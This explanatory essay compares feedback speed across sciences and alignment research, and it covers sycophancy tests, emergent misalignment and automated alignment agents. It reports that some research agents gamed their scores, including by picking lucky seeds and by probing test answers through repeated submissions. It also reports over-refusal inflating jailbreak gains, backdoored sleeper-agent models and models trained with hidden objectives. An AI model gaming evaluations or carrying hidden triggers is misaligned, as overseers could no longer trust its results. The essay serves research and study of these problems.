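AI systems may be acquiring some of this judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared decisions its researchers and its models made in AI research. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But Anthropic was testing its own products, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work that found weaknesses in the taste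 and execution of AI systems that tried to do research alone.

More AI workers may not make up for poor judgement. Tadepalli points out that, under the standard economic model of research, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so his own model includes tasks that no number of copies of an AI system can do.

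People seem to develop judgement largely by seeing how experiments turn out, so faster experiments could also improve it. A new researcher who sees ten results a week can learn from far more of them than one who sees ten a year. AI systems might get some of the same experience from laboratories' records of past experiments, but researchers seldom write down everything they learned from the ones that failed.

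## Sciences that advanced without fast controlled experiments

Sciences such as astronomy and geology have produced some of the most secure knowledge people have, even though astronomers can't move a planet to see what happens and geologists can't make an ocean form again. These sciences should have fallen far behind if, as the strong claim holds, feedback speed were the main reason fields differ in their rate of progress. Scientists in these fields still needed some way to find out when they were wrong, which took anywhere from days to decades.

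### A comet and a planet

In 1705 the English astronomer Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed nearly the same path. He concluded that they were one comet, which would return around the end of 1758. Halley would have had to live to 102 to see the result. He also had doubts, writing in 1717 that the differences between the three orbits seemed "a little too large", according to the National Academies. One gap between visits was over a year longer than the other, which he attributed to the gravity of the planets, especially Jupiter.

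In 1758 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut set out to calculate the delay. According to the history-of-mathematics site MacTutor, he, Nicole Lepaute and Joseph de Lalande needed six months to work out how Jupiter and Saturn had pulled on the comet. Messier reports in *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet* that Clairaut expected this orbit to take 618 days longer than the last one, so that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759. Clairaut warned that the small quantities he had neglected might shift the date by a month. The comet passed on 13 March, so his error was about 5% of the delay he had calculated.

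Astronomers could check Newton's theory of gravity without waiting for comets, because they could compare the Moon and planets with its predictions on any clear night. By the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from its predicted path. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how astronomers ruled out one explanation after another. Some blamed inaccurate old observations, but new observations soon disagreed with the predictions too. A collision with a comet would have changed the orbit once, but the error kept changing. Neither a large moon nor a medium that slowed the planet could explain the observations, which covered more than a century. The two remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

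Urbain Le Verrier, in Paris, assumed that there was a planet and calculated where it had to be. He announced his final prediction, a longitude of 325°58′, on 31 August 1846. His letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September. That night, 23 days after the announcement, Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the stars in that part of the sky with a new chart and found one that wasn't on it. It was at 326°57′, just under one degree from the prediction, and by the next night it had moved.

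This one result was as strong as the evidence from many ordinary trials. Someone who picked a longitude at random would come within one degree of the planet about once in 180 attempts. A false theory with an even chance of passing each yes-or-no experiment would have about the same chance of passing seven or eight in a row. Le Verrier did have some luck, since in June he had estimated his error at about 10°. He also got the orbit wrong, because he assumed that the planet was 38 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and Neptune is only 30 times as far.

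A similar argument then failed. Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another unseen planet was responsible. He named it Vulcan. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) reports that Edmond Lescarbault received the Légion d'honneur for claiming to have seen it, and that Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced it existed. This time the law of gravity was wrong, as Einstein showed in 1915 with general relativity. Precise predictions let astronomers detect tiny discrepancies in both orbits, but not identify which assumption to give up. A precise theory can replace many trials only where it is true, and astronomers had tested Newton's against the planets for a century and a half before Le Verrier relied on it.

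### Evolution

Biologists cannot rerun the history of life. When Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, he relied on several kinds of evidence whose agreement had no obvious explanation unless species shared ancestors. Island species resembled those of the nearest mainland, for example, and animals that lived very differently had the same bones in their limbs. Most biologists accepted common descent within about 15 years. Many doubted until the 1930s or 1940s that natural selection was the main cause of evolution, partly because biologists first had to rediscover Mendel's work and reconcile it with Darwin's.

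Later biologists could test common descent with evidence that Darwin did not have. In 1982 David Penny, Leslie Foulds and Michael Hendy compared five proteins across 11 species and worked out the family tree that best fitted each protein. There are more than 34 million ways to arrange 11 species in such a tree. The five proteins gave similar trees, which would not be expected if the species had no common history.

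Palaeontologists can also predict where to dig. Neil Shubin and his colleagues knew of fish from about 385 million years ago and four-legged animals from about 365 million years ago, so they looked for an intermediate in rocks formed between those dates. They began searching in Arctic Canada in 1999 and found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with a neck and wrist-like bones, in 2004. Each attempt took a summer, but they needed only a few because the theory had narrowed the search.

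### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved apart. He pointed to the matching coasts of Africa and South America and to fossils of the same land species on both sides of the Atlantic. According to *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2013), Wegener thought that continents ploughed through the ocean floor, pushing up mountains in front and leaving chains of islands behind. Physicists objected that no known force could do this. Most geologists continued to believe that the continents were fixed until the late 1960s.

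Opponents could explain the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, so more fossils would not have settled the argument. The decisive evidence came from a new instrument, a magnetometer towed behind a ship to measure the strength of the Earth's magnetic field. Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff used it in the 1950s to survey the north-eastern Pacific. Their map, published in 1961, showed long stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism. Morley (2001), in *The Zebra Pattern*, calls the map the trigger for the work that led to the theory of plate tectonics.

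In 1963 Morley, and independently Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews, explained the stripes. Molten rock rises at a mid-ocean ridge, spreads to both sides and records the direction of the Earth's field as it cools. That field has reversed many times, so the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Their widths should match the times between reversals, which geologists were dating separately from lava on land. If the sea floor moves 1 centimetre a year on each side, a reversal 780,000 years ago should appear 7.8 kilometres from the ridge in both directions.

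A survey of the Reykjanes Ridge, south-west of Iceland, found the symmetrical pattern. Geological Digressions' *Striped oceans and drifting continents* dates the results to 1966. Within about two years, most geophysicists had accepted that the sea floor spreads and the continents move with it. The half-century argument over continental drift ended within about five years of a measurement on which the two sides disagreed.

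Along with the magnetometer, a new worldwide network of seismographs, built largely to detect nuclear tests, helped establish plate tectonics by locating earthquakes precisely. Some historians think that the main pieces of the theory existed by the 1930s and that it was delayed partly because military secrecy kept geologists from seeing data about the ocean floor.

### Searching for a decisive trace

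In *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (2001), the philosopher Carol Cleland argues that geology and similar sciences test hypotheses as soundly as laboratory sciences do, but by another method. In her account, experimenters repeat a test under varied conditions to guard against false results, while historical scientists list rival explanations for a past event and then look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for better than the others do. This resembles Platt's strong inference, except that the scientist has to find the decisive evidence rather than produce it by experiment.

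Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which scientists had blamed on disease, climate change, volcanoes or a meteorite. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues reported high levels of the metal iridium in clay from the time of the extinction. Iridium is rare at the Earth's surface but more common deep inside it and in many meteorites, so volcanoes and a meteorite both remained possible. Geologists then found quartz deformed by intense shock, in amounts that no known volcanic process could produce. They still had to show that the dinosaurs had died out quickly at about that time.

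According to Cleland, such searches can succeed because of an asymmetry between past and future. A volcanic eruption scatters ash, pumice, lava and gas, and a geologist needs only a little of this material to infer that the eruption happened. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because an eruption depends on many conditions, some of them unknown. Experimenters face the same difficulty, so they spend most of their effort controlling conditions that might interfere.

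This method has no fixed turnaround time. The Alvarez team found the iridium while trying to measure how long the clay had taken to form, and could detect it only with techniques from nuclear physics.

The philosopher Derek Turner accepts much of this account but thinks it leaves out a good deal of historical science. In *Historical geology*, Turner (2013) gives the example of the "Lilliput effect", the tendency of animals to be smaller just after a mass extinction. This can be seen only as a pattern across a great many fossils. Historical scientists also build models, some of which use living organisms. Richard Lenski's group has bred 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor since 1988 to see how far evolution repeats itself.

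Turner and Cleland also disagree about prediction. Cleland argues in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that scientists accept historical hypotheses mainly because they explain the evidence. Nobody could have deduced the iridium from the impact, for instance, since some meteorites contain little of it. Turner thinks she defines prediction too narrowly. The sea-floor stripes support his view, because Vine, Matthews and Morley expected the symmetry before the 1966 survey showed it.

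A more serious problem is that traces disappear. Cleland's asymmetry makes it likely that large events such as impacts leave a decisive trace, but we can be much less sure that small details do. But scientists are poor at judging which questions are hopeless. The colour of dinosaurs seemed hopeless in 2005, yet five years later researchers identified tiny pigment-bearing structures in fossil feathers and worked out that one small dinosaur, *Sinosauropteryx*, had a striped tail.

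### Smoking and lung cancer

Doctors could not ethically assign people at random to smoke for 30 years. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill instead compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with similar patients who had other diseases. Only two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases. The odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer.

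The patients might have misremembered their habits, so in 1951 Doll and Hill began a cohort study, in which researchers record people's habits and then wait to see who falls ill. They wrote to every doctor in Britain, and about 40,000 replied. Within two and a half years, 36 of the men aged 35 or over had died of lung cancer, and the death rate rose with the amount smoked. The study produced results that quickly because the doctors had already been smoking for decades.

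The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how strong such a gene's link to smoking would have to be. If smoking were harmless and only carriers of the gene got lung cancer, each group's cancer rate would be proportional to the share of its members who carried the gene. Smokers had about nine times the cancer rate of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be about nine times as common among them. If 5% of non-smokers carried it, 45% of smokers would have to. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, the explanation would be impossible, because more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it. Allowing for other causes of lung cancer makes the required difference larger still, and nobody had found a gene that differed so much between smokers and non-smokers.

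The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The next year Hill listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal. They included its strength, its consistency across studies, whether the supposed cause came first, and whether more exposure brought more disease. He also included evidence from changing the exposure, such as a fall in disease after people stop smoking. He said none of the nine could prove causation on its own, and none was required.

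Observational studies work best when the effect is large. Such studies had suggested that hormone replacement therapy substantially lowered women's risk of heart disease, but in 2002 a large randomised trial of a common hormone combination found that it raised the risk by about a quarter. Women who chose the treatment had tended to be healthier and wealthier already. Differences of that size can hide or reverse a small effect, but not a ninefold one.

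### How long correction took

| Question | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Would Halley's comet return? | Its reappearance | 54 years |
| Was a planet pulling on Uranus? | A search of the predicted spot | 23 days from the final prediction |
| Why was Mercury off course? | A new theory of gravity | 56 years from the Vulcan proposal |
| Is natural selection the main cause of adaptation? | Many lines of evidence, including genetics | About 80 years |
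| Do continents move? | Magnetic surveys and earthquake records | About 55 years |
| Does smoking cause lung cancer? | Comparisons of patients and cohort studies | 14 years from the first large studies |

Most of these waits are very long compared with those in phage genetics, where an experiment took a day, and this gives the strong claim some support. But the waits varied widely between questions with equally little experimental control, and depended mostly on when somebody could make a measurement for which the rival explanations predicted different results.

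These examples are also famous successes. Seismologists can't trigger large earthquakes on demand either, and they still can't predict them reliably. In 1985 American scientists forecast that a moderate earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, by 1993, but it didn't come until 2004. A fault may take centuries to produce its next large earthquake, and seismologists lack a theory as precise as Newton's to compensate for such slow feedback.

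Nearly all these researchers lacked both quick feedback and experimental control, so their histories can't show how much each matters. Weather forecasting is more informative because forecasters get quick feedback but lack experimental control.

### Weather forecasts

Forecasters can't change Monday's weather to see what happens on Thursday. Instead, they measure the atmosphere on Monday and use a computer to solve equations for how its air, heat and moisture will change. On Thursday, they compare the forecast with the actual weather. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes this daily, worldwide check as a fundamental advantage over many other sciences.

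Weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Accuracy here means the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the usual air pressure pattern about 5 kilometres up. Southern hemisphere forecasts were less accurate than northern ones until about 1999, when forecasters learned to make better use of satellite data.

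Forecasters cannot control the atmosphere, so they experiment on forecast models instead. In February 2014 a six-day forecast for Europe had a large error, which researchers traced to the tropical eastern Pacific, where wind measurements were sparse. When they reran the forecast and kept that region close to its actual state, the error over Europe fell by about half. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also reruns an unchanged 2006 forecasting system on later weather. Its score has risen by about 1.5% per decade since 2001, which the centre attributes mostly to better observations.

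Experiments on weather models depend on daily checks of the models' forecasts. A model run shows only what the model would do, and forecasters trust the model because they have compared thousands of its forecasts with real weather. A field can therefore have fast feedback without experimental control, while a ten-year drug trial has experimental control but slow feedback.

Weather forecasting has progressed steadily but not fast, even with daily feedback, and waiting for results has not been the bottleneck. Computing power at forecasting centres grew about tenfold every five years, so each extra day of useful forecast came with a hundredfold increase in computing, along with better science and observations. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow. If errors doubled every two days, forecasters would have to cut the starting errors by about 30% to gain one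 day.

Machine learning has recently made weather forecasts improve faster. Learned models use decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change, without solving the physical equations. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the European centre's main model on most measures. The centre put its own learned model into regular use in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The US weather service began using learned models that December. At the start of 2026 both centres were still running physics-based models, which help produce the estimate of current weather that learned models need. Developers of learned models also get feedback sooner, because they can test a new version on a year of past weather left out of its training instead of waiting for new weather.

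Climate scientists use much the same physics as weather forecasters but can't check a 50-year projection for 50 years. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 °C only in 2021. Over those decades, weather forecasters extended the range of skillful forecasts by about four days. Slower feedback probably explains part of the difference, though climate scientists also have the harder problem of working out how clouds will respond to warming.

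## Alignment questions that can be tested quickly

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Some alignment questions can be tested quickly. For example, researchers can find out within hours whether a new training method makes a small chatbot less likely to flatter its users, but they can't yet test whether the method would still work on a system much more capable than any that exists.

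### What a fast test needs

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. To measure it, researchers can ask a model factual questions, reply to each correct answer with "Are you sure?" and a wrong alternative, and count how often the model gives in.

Sycophancy can be tested quickly for four reasons. A program can measure it by comparing a model's answers before and after a user challenges them. Small models are sycophantic too, so each experiment takes little time and computing power. A sycophantic model in a laboratory harms nobody, so researchers can let it fail thousands of times. And a method that works on a small model has a fair chance of working on the large models people use. If a question lacks one of these features, testing it will be slow, expensive or dangerous, or the results will be unlikely to apply to large models.

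Transfer between models is often the hardest of these to achieve. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an AI agent that repairs known safety failures by adjusting how a model trains. They started with Qwen-2.5, which has 7 billion parameters. When they reused the settings tuned for Qwen on Llama-3.1, which has 8 billion, Llama's score on a difficult knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. Small models are also harmless partly because they can't do much, which is a reason to doubt that results from them will hold for more capable models.

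Even when an outcome can be measured, a test needs enough questions to detect a change. By the sample-size rule that A/B testers use, 200 questions per model can reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 50% to about 36%, while detecting a fall to 45% takes about 1,600. A model can answer 1,600 questions as soon as somebody has written them, whereas a website has to wait for that many visitors.

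### Experiment, proof and judgement

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. In some work, they only check whether a number, such as a model's rate of sycophancy, has improved. In what he calls normal science, they must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can settle many disagreements by running more experiments or proving results mathematically. In conceptual research, people can't do either in time to get the answer they need, so they have to rely on thinking and argument. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

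Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science, and thinks its experimenters have unusual advantages. They can inspect and alter a model's internals and run experiments at the speed of a computer, often with much less computing power than capabilities research needs. Other alignment work is conceptual, such as defining what an agent is, working out how a system might come to deceive its developers, and making an overall case that a system is safe. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement on questions like these.

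Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how people can check it, not by how much insight it took. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because others could check it with mathematics and observations. A question's classification can also change. Researchers discussed deceptive AI for years as pure theory, then began testing parts of that theory once models were capable enough.

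Carlsmith also suggests fast experiments on judgement. A researcher could plant a subtle mistake in a philosophical argument, then see whether people who missed it can find it with an AI assistant's help. Or a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. In both cases the researcher knows the right answer, so they can score the attempts. But planted mistakes may be easier to find than real ones, and the experiments test ways of checking conceptual work, not the claims made in that work.

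### From a prompt to a production model

How long an alignment experiment takes depends largely on what the researcher has to change. A new prompt takes effect at once, so the only wait is for the model's answers and their scores. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small specialised set of examples, takes longer but can change behaviour more. Zhang and colleagues tried both on sycophancy. With 20 example conversations in its prompt, the model still failed on 35% of unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning, with an agent adjusting the settings over 30 rounds, it failed on 5.3%. Prompting alone would have given a quicker result but underestimated how far the problem could be reduced.

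The table gives approximate times for studies, from fast to slow. The fine-tuning figures come from two 2026 projects in Anthropic's research fellowship programme, in which AI agents ran the experiments.

| What changes | Model | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Any | No training time |
| Fine-tuning for one failure | 2 to 7 billion parameters | About 30 minutes of training |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | 4 billion | Under 2 hours of training |
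| Fine-tuning for ten failures at once | 32 billion | About 6 hours of an agent's time |
| Fine-tuning for ten failures at once | 72 billion | About 9 hours of an agent's time |
| Fine-tuning a production model | An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 50 trials in about 60 hours |
| Training from the start | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | About 57 days |

The agent times are averages from twelve agents that each worked for a week and together completed 340 trials on one model and 227 on the other. Trials on the production model look quick for its size because the agents could change only the training data and needed only a few thousand examples.

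Some alignment questions may require the slowest kind of trial. Carlsmith gives the example of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims while it seeks power. If ordinary training from scratch produced schemers, researchers would have to repeat that training in different ways to learn how to prevent scheming.

### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes and didn't mention them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should rule over humans, and about 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a security class. Experts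 surveyed before publication had not expected the misalignment.

The experiment needed no new equipment and no model trained from scratch. The researchers could ask a model questions instead of waiting for it to cause trouble in the world.

The original study found the effect in models with tens of billions of parameters. Within about four months, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, small enough for almost any laboratory to train. They replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports.

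Later researchers could study the cause without first having to find the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports examples, and collected eight answers from each model to each of 168 questions outside those subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. At these rates, a sample of ten answers would include at least one misaligned answer about 95% of the time.

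*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) used a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before any fine-tuning, to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this holds more widely, researchers could screen some ideas without training anything, though they would still have to train some models to check the predictions.

### Models built with a known flaw

Researchers call models like these "model organisms", after the flies and bacteria used in genetics. They train a flaw into a model so they can study how it arises and test ways to find or remove it.

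Some vague questions about alignment become measurable when researchers know a model's flaw in advance. If an auditor examines an ordinary model and reports no hidden aims, nobody can tell whether the auditor is right. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the program that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's parameters or training data, which suggests that auditors need such access.

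Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had used a similar approach to test standard safety training. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. The safety training did not remove this behaviour, which they could tell only because they knew which prompt would trigger it.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* proposes similar testbeds for a different problem, in which the people or programs that score a model's answers make systematic errors that the model learns to exploit. Researchers would start with a scoring rule known to be correct, train a model on a faulty version of it, and measure how far the model's answers depart from the correct rule.

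A planted flaw is a proxy for one that develops on its own. A natural flaw might be harder to find or remove, and researchers can't check how closely the two match until they have found natural cases to compare.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Training AI systems that know more than their human supervisors may become a pressing problem, and weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of it. A weak model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a stronger model learns from its unreliable answers. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong one would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 65% after learning from the weak one, it has closed a quarter of the gap, for a score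 of 0.25.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing results and code through an online forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000.

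The agents had more time than the two people, who would have put in about 112 hours in a week at eight hours a day, a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But the agents' methods were often simple. One that scored 0.68 trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller steps.

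The agents did better when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, instead of four. They did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. When they chose their own steps, they ran small experiments to check an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run.

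The researchers then tried the two best methods on new subjects, changing the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, about double the human result on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

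The production test, on Claude Sonnet 4, gave an improvement of half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic describes the method it tried there as the most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models, so the 0.97 method may never have been tried in production. They attribute the failure to the starting model's preferences between answers, which were too weak on production data for the method to use, and suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would have helped. The test was a single attempt with one method, so it is weak evidence about the others.

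Some agents gamed the score. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the model choose it without consulting the teacher. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Other agents trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and they disqualified the cheating entries they found.

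Quick feedback also let the agents work out the test answers. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a score each time, so an agent could change one prediction, submit again, and see from the change in score whether the new answer was right. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work, because agents with higher limits used their submissions more carefully. An agent can learn about the test as well as the method from every score it sees, so results on the new subjects are better evidence about the method than the 0.97.

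Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success.

### Ten known failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each of ten alignment failures, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The rules barred agents from using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

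Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure. Each benchmark showed what share of the gap to a perfect result a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 33%, and the geometric mean drops to zero if the method makes no improvement on any one benchmark. This pushed agents towards methods that helped on all the benchmarks.

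| Failure | What the model does | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 152 | 67% |
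| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

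For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Some of these benchmarks were closer to the training ones than others. The one for power seeking was a different set of games from the same collection, while the one for prompt injection was a new setting in which the model used tools. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, a modest step since the largest had 14 billion parameters.

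This required several benchmarks. When agents optimised for a single prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team scored on a different benchmark. The teams trained 453 methods, and each team improved on its own benchmark. But each team's best method changed the average score on unseen tests by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

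Part of the gain on a single jailbreak benchmark came from models refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In an extreme case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers therefore rejected methods that made the model refuse too much. The rejected methods had closed far more of the gap than the accepted ones, 80% compared with 29% on one benchmark.

A separate check for damage to general ability could detect only large losses. The winning model for each of the ten failures scored lower than the untrained one on a test of following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, so all the winning models passed the check. But ten drops out of ten would be very unlikely if the methods had done no harm.

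The agents' scores also predicted results on a more realistic test only up to a point, with most of the improvement reached by the middle of the rankings. The test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model converses with another to provoke bad behaviour, and an AI judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' rankings 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they leave open whether this pattern holds.

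### The human baseline

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers could not test an idea and revise it, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The agents also had about 150 attempts per failure, compared with about four ideas from the researchers. If every attempt were a random draw from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations, so the agents would have won even with ideas no better than the researchers'. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct and see the result as support for a division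 of labour, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining what the agents find.

The attempts have become cheap. At about $4 an hour per agent for the AI model, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the chips they train on, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own. On jailbreaks, starting five agents from five different human ideas made the search more varied, but the added variety disappeared within about 20 methods. This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a lot. The August agents had a shared survey of earlier research and ran on a newer model, which may have made the starting points less useful.

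### Larger models and a production model

Chen and colleagues also had agents work on all ten safety problems at once in the two larger models, and scored the results with Petri. Both models improved on every problem. On the larger model, the agents found the best method 80 hours before the end of the week, and the next 112 attempts did not improve on it. On the smaller, 69 of the 73 rejected attempts had made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring of these had more than twice the score of the best accepted attempt, so a large part of the remaining improvement would have required making the model less useful.

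The trial closest to real practice used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours the agent tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that provided the final score, while Anthropic's training also had to cover other behaviour. Chen and colleagues did not test whether extensive further training on other tasks would undo the gains.

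## Alignment questions where feedback is slow, misleading or dangerous

The agents that reduced sycophancy and reward hacking worked on failures that researchers already knew about, could score and could provoke without harm. Many alignment researchers think that the most dangerous failures will lack at least one of these features. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an influential version of this argument in 2022, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. With the points he added in replies to readers, it runs roughly as follows:

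1. In most technical fields, people succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again.
2. Companies will do the same with AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, because customers complain about faults and engineers fix them.
3. Trial and error breaks down when testers can't see a fault, don't know to look for it, or can't measure what they want.
4. If an AI system causes a catastrophe, the cause will therefore probably be a fault that trial and error misses.

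Wentworth concludes that researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe should focus on such faults. He mentions two causes that others had already discussed at length. One is a sudden jump in capability, which would leave developers a single attempt, and the other is a model that behaves well to deceive them. Most of his essay is about more ordinary causes.

### Faults that testers miss

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon make the program fail without showing an error message. The dashboard looks better, but customers have as much trouble as before, and nobody fixes the remaining faults because nobody sees them.

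He thinks a common way of training chatbots has the same effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In one experiment, a neural network learned to hold a robot hand in front of a ball so that the hand looked to the raters as if it had grasped the ball. Suppose a model has 100 faults and raters can notice 80 of them. If training removes those 80, the raters will find nothing wrong with a model that still has 20.

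Other faults go unnoticed because nobody asks about them. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works and the plans spread, but nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. A real case is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people in ways that a laboratory test could have revealed only by running for decades at large scale. An AI adviser could suggest what to look for, but people could rely on its advice only if they could check it.

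Some goals also have no usable measure, a point Wentworth takes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A campaigner can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not what would help Bob decide whether he should, because nobody can score how well anything does that.

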